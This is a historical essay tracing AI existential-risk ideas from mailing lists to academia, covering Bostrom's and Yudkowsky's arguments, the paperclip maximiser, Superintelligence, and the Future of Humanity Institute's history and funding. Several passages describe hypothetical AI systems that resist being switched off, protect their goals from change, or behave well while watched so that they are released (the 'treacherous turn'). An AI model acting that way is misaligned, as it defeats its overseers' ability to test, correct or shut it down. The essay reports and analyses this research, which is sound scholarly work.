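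Bostrom argued that nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error. He put the total probability of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but he called this a "subjective opinion" and gave no calculation. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1%, because so much was at stake.

From this he derived a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule, a poorer world with a 9% chance of disaster is better than a rich one with a 10% chance. Bostrom didn't want people to apply the rule absolutely, because there are other moral goals. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin would imply that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", because some risk of extinction always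 remains and so the worst case is the same whatever anyone does.

### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

The 2002 paper left open the question of how much delay matters. Many people alive now would like to become posthuman themselves. If their survival is part of what makes a future desirable, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

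Bostrom took up the cost of delay in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which appeared in *Utilitas*, a journal of utilitarian philosophy. Its readers had no special reason to care about transhumanism, but many of them did care about adding up welfare. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
2. Suppose that an average star could support 10<sup>10</sup> biological people. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once.
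3. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10<sup>23</sup> lives. That is roughly 30 trillion a second.

Bostrom also gives a larger figure, 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century, for minds running on computers. A star might power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain might need 10<sup>17</sup>, which allows 10<sup>25</sup> minds per star.

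Delay loses potential lives, but safety matters more because galaxies last for billions of years. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so at 10<sup>23</sup> lives a century the future would contain 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point adds 10<sup>28</sup> lives in expectation. A delay of 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries, loses the same number. One percentage point of safety therefore justifies waiting about 10 million years, far longer than any delay a policy is likely to cause. *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* quotes the abstract, which says that utilitarians should aim to maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace.

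The number of people per star cancels out of this comparison. A reader who finds 10<sup>23</sup> people absurd can use ten billion instead and still get 10 million years, as long as that population lasts for a billion years. The enormous populations do matter when comparing existential risk reduction with helping people alive today.

"Astronomical Waste" gives less support to any particular AI policy than it may seem to. In March 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that people should create a powerful AI as fast as possible, partly because delay made a devastating war more likely. Someone who believed that could agree with all of the paper and still want to hurry, because they would consider speed safer.

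The argument also depends on several ethical premises. The most disputed is that creating an extra happy person is a benefit comparable to helping an existing one. Philosophers who hold "person-affecting" views, which Bostrom discusses in the paper, deny this because nobody is worse off for never having existed. If they are right, and if nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible loss, but similar in scale to the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one major priority among several. Speed becomes more important again if life extension might let people alive today enjoy the distant future.

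Other critics reject the equal weight that the argument gives to future people, or object to acting on tiny probabilities. People who prioritize preventing suffering doubt that the extra lives would be good on balance. In *Superlative Summary* (2007), an exchange on a blog critical of transhumanism, a correspondent who found Bostrom's argument convincing listed his differences with the blog's writer, including that the writer put more value on solving immediate problems and left more for future generations to decide.

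The argument also has an empirical premise, that humanity will stay safe once it becomes safe. If every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk adds only one. Humanity can expect a billion-year future only if later risks fall almost to zero. David Thorstad makes objections of this kind in "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", and they are harder to dismiss than the ethical objections because even a committed utilitarian has to answer them.

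### Two drafts, eight mailing lists

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent SL4 and seven other lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). One was about biases in human judgement. He intended the other, "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it.

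The next day Hibbard objected to the passage of the draft in which Yudkowsky criticised him. Yudkowsky had quoted Hibbard's happiness rule, as published in 2001, and asked whether a machine that followed it would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused the idea with a primitive neural network and that a superintelligence would hardly mistake a smiley face for a person. He also said he had improved the proposal in 2004, so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness is by checking whether people agreed with it.

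Yudkowsky explained in his reply why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people who held the views he was attacking. Most of them had expressed those views in conversation or on email lists, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a journal article. Hibbard became the book's example of a mistake partly because he had published his views, as academics are expected to do. Yudkowsky would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

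The technical argument that followed was better than the draft's. Yudkowsky had used a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army neural network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones when its designers wanted it to detect tanks. On 12 June he distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people would wish. Any competent machine can distinguish a smiley face from a smiling human. But suppose it is trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen cats, dogs, boats and cars, marked as bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" fit those examples equally well. They give different results only for smiley faces, which weren't in the training set, and more intelligence doesn't reveal which rule the designers had in mind.

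In the same message Yudkowsky applied this point to Hibbard's 2004 version, arguing that a machine rewarded for people's agreement might count the chirps of tiny molecular speakers as agreement. Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for matching their agreement would learn to classify as they do. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the machine still has to classify what counts as "agreement", just as it had to classify "happiness". Hibbard had a stronger point when he asked whether reinforcement learning *must* fail or only might. Yudkowsky had an example of how it could go wrong and a general reason to worry, but not a proof. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could show.

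Hanson (2006) raised a different objection in *Two draft papers*, a message of 10 June. He called the biases chapter excellent but said that the AI chapter relied almost entirely on "unarticulated intuitions" for its claim that one isolated AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. He pointed out that people already share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share with each other. An AI's advantage in sharing ideas internally would therefore have to be enormous before it could outpace everyone else combined.

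The AI chapter's title changed before publication to "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which is the title Hibbard (2006) gives in *Reply to AIRisk*. In the other chapter's title, "judgment" became "judgement". Yudkowsky promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's response but refused to replace the quotation from Hibbard, saying that Hibbard's later papers had no paragraph as clear to an outsider. In the published text, as quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the question about tiny molecular smiley faces has the same wording as in the June draft, except for the form of the citation.

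The larger changes came between the 2001 design and the 2006 draft. By June 2006 Yudkowsky couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, though he still agreed with some of its criticisms of other methods. He wrote, "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". What began as a plan for building something therefore became mostly a warning in the academic version.

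Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard's politics also got into the book, though not in the chapter on AI. In 2003 he had told Hibbard that the problem was people destroying the world by accident. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the same thought: even "faceless corporations" and "meddling governments" need a world in which to pursue their goals, so if the Earth is destroyed it will probably be by mistake. The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out Hibbard's explanation, because rivalry can cause the mistake by leading each side to take a risk that neither would take alone. The AI chapter presents Hibbard only as a case of technical failure, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that his main argument was for public control.

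Most of the biases chapter reviews experiments on human judgement. When psychologists asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer fell outside the range more than 40% of the time. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies this finding to experts who estimate the safety of nuclear reactors by much the same method. Academics in other fields could check this sort of evidence. The AI chapter had no comparable experiments to draw on, which may be why Hanson reacted so differently to the two chapters.

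*Global Catastrophic Risks* included both chapters alongside work on asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, and Bostrom's institute held a conference of the same name in 2008. Publication by a university press gave the argument standing. But one of the book's editors already shared Yudkowsky's concern, and the other, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, had commented on Bostrom's 2002 paper. The chapters therefore faced an easier test than an article sent to strangers would have.

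### The paperclip maximiser

The field's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The earliest securely dated mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain how a machine might come to have this goal, because his point was that a mind could defeat humanity and still have nothing in it worth admiring.

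Bostrom used the paperclip example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003. The paper was on his website by about 5 August. It credits nobody for the example, though it cites Yudkowsky on other matters. Since authors submit conference papers months in advance, the two men may have been writing at about the same time, or one may have heard the example from the other in conversation. Yudkowsky believes he used it in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that message.

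Bostrom changed the example to illustrate a design error. In his version, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. This is the version most people know, and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traces a popular computer game to Bostrom's paper.

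Subscribers to SL4 were discussing paperclips by 15 February 2004, about four months earlier than one reconstruction from the archives suggests. One of them, Keith Henson, thought that a machine might consider what paperclips are for, switch to report covers and eventually question the need to fasten papers together. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He argued that learning would improve its methods without changing its goal: "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated".

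A decade later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used paperclips to show that modest goals can be dangerous too. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips may go on using resources to check its count after reaching a million, because it can never be completely certain that the count is correct.

The LessWrong wiki has since renamed the example. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has said that he originally meant a failure of "inner alignment", in which training leaves a machine with a different goal from the one its designers gave it, and the new goal looks random to them. Bostrom's story is about "outer alignment", where the designers specify the wrong goal. The 2003 message fits either reading. In the 2004 exchange, though, Yudkowsky advised people who want something besides paperclips not to build a paperclip optimiser, which sounds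 more like a badly chosen goal than one that emerged by accident. His later recollection may be right, but the earlier messages don't confirm it.

### *Superintelligence* (2014)

Henson suggested that a clever enough machine would reconsider a stupid goal. Yudkowsky had once held a stronger version of this view, and in December 2004 he described his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a mistake. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the opposite view into two named theses, which became the core of a chapter in *Superintelligence*.

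The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi both have reason to avoid being switched off, keep their goals from being changed, become more intelligent and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008).

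Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and it would be true even if every machine ever built were kind. Bostrom's argument that AI is dangerous also requires that it be hard to give a machine good goals and easy for a machine with bad ones to become powerful. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that the case relies on two meanings of intelligence. The machine that outgrows human control has general intelligence, which would seem to include thinking about which goals are worth having, while the machine that never questions its goal of making paperclips has only skill at reaching goals. Their objection, published in a philosophy journal, is close to the one Henson made nearly two decades earlier. A defender can reply that skill at reaching goals is enough for both steps, since a machine could use it to improve itself and overpower people without asking whether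 it should.

The book also supplied some of the detail that Hanson had found missing in 2006. Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff, meaning the rate at which intelligence grows, as "optimisation power" (the effort and skill going into improvements) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of making them). Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is steady, and if it rises faster, growth slows. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Nobody had measured recalcitrance, so Hanson could accept the equation and put in different numbers.

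Bostrom also added the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine behaves well during development only because it isn't yet powerful enough to do anything else, whereas Bostrom's understands that its makers are watching and behaves well so that they will let it out. This makes testing much less informative, since a safe machine and a patient, dangerous one would both behave well. Bostrom also sorted the possible remedies into limiting what a machine can do and shaping what it wants, and proposed that anyone developing superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. That principle partly matches Hibbard's, although Hibbard wanted elected governments to enforce it.

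The table gives the earliest dated forms of five of these ideas that are easy to trace.

| Claim | Early online form | Early academic form | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine given a harmless task destroys everyone | Minsky's Goldbach example, as reported by Yudkowsky in October 2000 | Bostrom, 2002 | A remark became one entry in a classification of risks |
| A machine trained to make people happy makes models of happy people | Yudkowsky's mannequins, SL4, May 2003 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Mannequins became smiley faces, and the dispute over regulation dropped out |
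| A machine might want only paperclips | Yudkowsky, Extropians, March 2003 | Bostrom's conference paper, summer 2003 | A worthless mind became a programming mistake |
| Intelligence doesn't bring good goals | Yudkowsky, SL4, February 2004 | Bostrom's conference paper, summer 2003; named in Bostrom, 2012 | A retort became a thesis with stated exceptions |
| A machine could improve itself explosively | Extropians, by 2000 | Good, 1965 | The lists argued about speed, and Bostrom's book added an equation |

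The last two rows are exceptions to the usual path from mailing lists to academia. Good's argument appeared in an academic volume long before email lists existed, and Bostrom was writing papers for academics in the same years that he and Yudkowsky were reading each other's work.

*Superintelligence* reached people the earlier papers hadn't. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later funded AI safety research. Bill Gates recommended it in 2015. Stuart Russell and the astronomer Martin Rees praised it on the cover. These endorsements helped the book, but they are weak evidence that it changed the endorsers' minds. Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre two years earlier. In May 2014, about two months before the book came out, Russell had signed a newspaper article about the dangers of AI with Stephen Hawking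 and two other physicists.

In a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that Bostrom had made the ethical problem look harder than it was. Davis reasoned that a superintelligence would understand people very well, so its designers could pick some admirable people who have died and tell it to do nothing they would seriously have disapproved of. Yudkowsky had faced a version of this argument from Hibbard in 2006, and his answer applies here too. Even if the machine knew exactly what those people would have thought, its designers would still have to find a way to make it act on those views.

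## What the research centres' own histories show

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom had been running the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford for nine years. Most of what outsiders know about those years comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff for a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and for a longer book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), which Bostrom has put on his website.

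Insiders' histories tend to leave out the other side. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment when Ough approached him, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with a short statement it had already released. Such histories also depend on the people who stayed. FHI hired on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended only about 30% of them. Sandberg lists failures, but they concern university politics and managing growth rather than mistakes in the research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the research was low quality and maybe even harmful.

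Unpublished work is missing too. In 2019 the staff listed things that might end the institute in a private document and voted on them. One suggestion, which got ten votes, was that too much of the research stayed in private documents and so had little effect on anyone else.

Anyone writing after 2014 knows that AI turned out to be FHI's most important topic, and may read too much into early mentions of it. Conference pages, old mission statements and a submission to a national research assessment were written at the time, and they don't always match what people later remembered.

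### How FHI began

Bostrom held a British Academy fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2003 to 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, he learned that James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Martin had made his money in information technology. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office.

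In 2005, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had received up to then, and a small part of it paid for FHI for three years. FHI's staff tell a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner, where Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough repeats the story but admits that it is second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom no longer remembers when each dinner took place and says there was no single turning point.

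So existential risk got into Oxford through a donor's gift, not by persuading the philosophers there. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Martin, as a single donor, could ignore all four. He believed that the 21st century would be a "make or break century" with many connected problems, a much broader worry than a badly designed superintelligence. His gift created a school of institutes, in which FHI was to look out for long-term issues that the more specialised ones might miss. The school also wanted researchers to explain how their results could change anything in practice.

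Sandberg came for his interview in July 2005. He and Bostrom had both belonged to the Extropians, and after he got the job they both lodged in the home of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. But Sandberg also had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and he had to satisfy members of the faculty, so he explained some neuroscience and described his skill at designing websites. Three more research fellows arrived in 2006. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics. Including Sandberg, that makes four, but he remembers only three salaried researchers besides the director, so one of the four may have had separate funding.

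### Paying the bills

FHI's first major project was on human enhancement rather than AI. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of enhancement, in which the Oxford group covered ways of improving thinking.

At first, the founders' transhumanism found a place in the university more easily than their warnings about AI. Human enhancement was the part of transhumanism that already interested medical ethicists. It also had a European grant and supporters in the same building, at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Work on superintelligence had none of these advantages. As late as 2011, FHI's most cited article was Bostrom and Sandberg's review of cognitive enhancement.

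The university influenced FHI partly through hiring. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and successful candidates needed work that these members could understand. Sandberg adds that senior posts were nearly impossible to arrange for anyone whose discipline belonged to a different faculty.

There was also pressure to publish. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI, then a very small group, counted 40 journal papers, or two a month, with 32 more in preparation, and another 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg admits that they did some less relevant research "just to pay the bills". He quotes an older LessWrong comment by someone from FHI, who said that a shortage of private donations forced it to "chase academic funding pots". The commenter was hoping for donations, which is a reason for caution, but Sandberg gave the same account in 2024, when FHI had closed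 and no longer needed them.

FHI's descriptions of itself became more cautious as well. In October 2005 FHI wrote on its website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Three years later its mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to bear on big questions, wording that Sandberg calls blander. None of the versions he collected, which run up to 2020, mentions AI or extinction.

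In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held a four-day conference on catastrophic risk, which was then one of its four research programmes, according to the *Global Catastrophic Risks* page on its website. FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists lectures by Yudkowsky on "Rationally Considering the End of the World", Hanson on social collapse, and James Hughes on avoiding "millennialist" biases, the habits of thought behind religious predictions of the end of the world. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener also spoke. Yudkowsky was now speaking to people who had never joined a transhumanist mailing list, but AI was only one of several topics.

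The University of Oxford entered a case study, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, under philosophy in the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that affects how much public money each university gets. The case study covers events up to April 2013 and presents Bostrom's research on existential risk as a success with governments, insurers and the press. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for FHI, though their faculty was willing to take credit for its work at the time.

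AI is almost absent from the case study. None of the five publications in it is mainly about AI, and the term appears only in a list of the topics in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The university described the Singularity Institute, which Bostrom advised, as bringing "rational analysis and rational strategy" to humanity's challenges, without mentioning that it worked on AI. By then Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence for about 15 years and was writing a book about it.

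### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI got out of hand, turned into a long research project, and eventually became *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and produced papers of its own. Meanwhile the work on enhancement was winding down, because its likely effect on the world looked small compared with that of AI and catastrophic risk, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions.

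Ough links the turn to AI with the early 2010s, when the "AI winter", a long period of slow progress and low expectations, was ending. The dates don't fit very well, because deep learning took off in 2012, three years after Bostrom began the book. Progress in AI may explain why the topic grew so much at FHI, but probably not why FHI took it up. It's also hard to find a funder who asked FHI to work on AI. Most of the money in those years came from Martin's school, which wanted broad work on the future, although some of the private donors may have cared more about AI.

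Sandberg describes the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 as the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI. The institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes it more broadly, as a meeting of philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, with "What holds together our experiences?" among its questions. The Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2011) called it a conference on "new kinds of intelligence".

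Part of the conference report survives in a comment on the LessWrong post *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*. One speaker discussed whether groups can be intelligent, and another discussed why high ability seems to benefit a person's society more than the person. In the session on machines, academics covered perception and learning, a Google researcher covered very large datasets, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed how to steer towards safe AI. Safety was a small part of the programme, and Sandberg's description was probably influenced by later events. But the conference brought useful people together. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees.

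FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Armstrong had already written a report for FHI in 2010 on "utility indifference", a way of designing a machine so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent some event, such as being switched off. In 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a journal paper on "oracles", AIs that their makers keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Yudkowsky had explored whether isolation could work ten years earlier, in role-playing games whose transcripts he kept secret, whereas anyone could read and criticise the arguments in the paper.

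### Winning over computer scientists

FHI held its next AI conference in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a broad range of human abilities. In September 2013 FHI hosted another, Philosophy and Theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote. That was eight months before his newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and ten months before *Superintelligence*. Russell was therefore in contact with Bostrom's circle before the book came out, though this doesn't show who influenced whom.

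In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico. A caption in Sandberg's report dates it to 2016. The Cambridge centre, which helped to organise the conference, says it led to an open letter from thousands of research leaders in favour of research on safe and beneficial AI. A computer scientist could support such research without accepting Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, or while thinking superintelligence was centuries away, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many people believed that older argument.

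The same non-profit held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which produced 23 principles for AI. The last is that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity, not one state or organisation. Bostrom had proposed much the same principle in his book.

Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. According to Sandberg, this was one reason FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences. This changed the kind of evidence they used. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that many machines would have a reason to resist being switched off. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong turned part of this worry into the mathematical question of whether a machine that learns by trial and error will learn to avoid interruptions if people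 keep interrupting it. They proved that one standard learning method does not, and that another needs only a small change to avoid the problem.

*Trial without Error* (2017), co-written by FHI's Owain Evans, reported an experiment in which a person spent about four hours watching a program learn to play Atari games and blocking any move that would have caused a catastrophe in the game. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. It prevented all the catastrophes that were easy to recognise, but only some of the more complicated ones.

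Nobody could have tested the machine in *Creating Friendly AI* like this, because it didn't exist. Researchers could test a program that plays Atari, but they could learn little about that machine from the results. The Atari program has no representation of being supervised, so it can't attempt Bostrom's treacherous turn.

FHI also included people who disagreed with Bostrom about what a superintelligence would look like. Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of separate AI services could do most of what people want without any single agent that has its own goals. His view is closer to Hanson's in 2008 than to anything in Yudkowsky's work.

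### New founders at Cambridge, Berkeley and Oxford

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the University of Oxford give different accounts of how the centre began. The centre's *About us* page starts with the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned at the beginning of the century that one species now holds the planet's future in its hands. He set up the centre at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The page doesn't mention Bostrom, but the University of Oxford claimed in its case study that his work had inspired the centre. Sandberg also credits FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with helping to establish the centre, as the centre's first executive director. Both accounts may be right, since the three founders may have become interested in the subject in different ways.

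Tallinn became involved through the Singularity Institute before helping to found a research centre at Cambridge. Someone from the institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found none, and was now a donor. The speaker was trying to win over an interviewer who saw few impressive achievements at the institute. The interviewer thought that talking to Tallinn might help to change that view, so endorsements evidently counted for a lot.

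Rees's interests are easier to see in what the centre studies. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted never becoming posthuman as a disaster, but did not count a collapse followed by recovery. The Cambridge centre's priorities are more or less the reverse. It works on biological and environmental risks as well as AI, and lists among its successes a set of Vatican workshops that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. A centre like this needs scientists, companies and governments to act together, so Yudkowsky's proposal to build a friendly superintelligence first is of little use to it.

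The centre was founded in 2012, when its founders became interested in the subject, but its first postdoctoral researchers didn't start until September 2015. Most of its research therefore came after both *Superintelligence* and the first successes of deep learning.

In 2016 the centre launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. Sandberg lists it among FHI's related projects, since Oxford was a partner. The new centre studied AI's benefits and present-day effects as well as its long-term dangers, so people could work there without having a view on whether AI could cause extinction.

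Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year. He kept the central claim of the Friendly AI literature, that a capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous, but dropped most of what had surrounded it, and his argument doesn't need a hard takeoff or a posthuman future. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off, because the owner's attempt to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

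Russell also changed who had to solve the problem. Yudkowsky had wanted a few exceptionally bright programmers to solve it first, but Russell thought the whole profession had to correct its mistake of defining AI as building machines that pursue fixed goals.

At Oxford, FHI recruited the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves in June 2016 for a programme on the foundations of effective altruism. Greaves later became the first director of the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018. Its researchers examined the moral argument of "Astronomical Waste" using the ordinary methods of philosophy and economics, and mostly left AI out. Ough calls the institute "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible".

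The ecologist Pueyo (2018) thought the academics had not moved far from the mailing lists. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, he argued that they still followed Yudkowsky's 2001 division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones. He also thought they treated the danger as a technical problem of matching a machine's goals to its programmer's, and ignored the economic system in which companies build the machines.

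In Pueyo's thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem, and the machines do exactly what competitive markets reward. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so competition favours firms that pay as little as possible to their workers and then to their shareholders. In the end even the rich are not safe, although nobody has made a programming mistake. Hibbard had also worried about machines that serve corporate profit, but he expected their owners to benefit. Pueyo seems to have finished his article around the end of 2016. The following year, FHI set up a group to work on the politics of AI.

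### What FHI handed on

FHI's researchers had already begun to study rivalry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's progress. In this model, people destroy the world by accident, as Yudkowsky had expected, but they are careless because they are competing.

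Sandberg explains that FHI turned to governance because, even if someone worked out how to make AI safe, getting other people to use the method would be a separate problem. In late 2017 FHI launched its Governance of AI Program under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The group published a research agenda, and its members and colleagues wrote about China's AI strategy, malicious uses of AI, and a "windfall clause" under which companies would promise to share extreme profits. The group became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

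The governance group looks like the best example of what Sandberg says FHI did, which was to notice a neglected subject, develop it in "the sheltered FHI greenhouse", attract talented people to it, and let it become independent once it was strong enough. But he also writes that the group left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions", and the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising the year before. Those would have been good reasons to leave whether or not the field was ready.

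The pattern fits some of FHI's side projects better. Its work on how insurers' shared models might cause a crisis passed to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. A sister programme that Bostrom directed produced a study of which jobs computers might take over, and this led to a separate programme on employment. Neither project was about existential risk. FHI stopped working on human enhancement largely because other topics seemed more important. Sandberg describes whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain into software, as still a small specialism.

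The evidence that FHI started fields is stronger than the evidence that it handed them on at the right moment. Dafoe's group had a research agenda and staff at Oxford when few other universities had anything similar. But Sandberg concedes that outside associates did "the lion's share" of the field-building for many of FHI's topics, and Ough thinks AI governance would have emerged anyway, but later and with fewer trained people. That seems about right, though we can't observe what would have happened without FHI.

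The departure also shows how much had changed since 2005, when Bostrom needed a university because hardly anyone else would have hosted research on the subject. By 2021 his largest team could leave the university and, by Sandberg's account, do very well outside it.

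## What the grant records show

By 2021, AI risk researchers could raise money without a university affiliation. Donors may have created the field's framing of the problem by paying researchers to adopt ideas they didn't already hold. They may have selected it by funding one existing view and not others, or followed it by funding ideas that people already accepted.

Dates help separate these explanations, since a donor can't have created a view that researchers held before the money arrived. Selection is harder to detect, because that requires knowing what happened to people who got no grants.

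### FHI's income

FHI is the best place to start because it opened ten years before the field's largest donors took an interest, and because Sandberg lists its main sources of income.

| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3m | Starting and running the institute |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, second round | £1.2m | Long-range technological change |
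| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | Risks from insurers' shared models |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76m | Not stated |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |

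Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 the Martin School provided 60% of FHI's funding, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. The first four rows of the table roughly match that split. But the percentages leave out the Future of Life Institute's awards and the European Union's money for the ENHANCE project, so the Martin School's true share must have been smaller.

Those four rows add up to about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. The 2018 award was worth up to £13.3 million over three years, more than ten times as much per year. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

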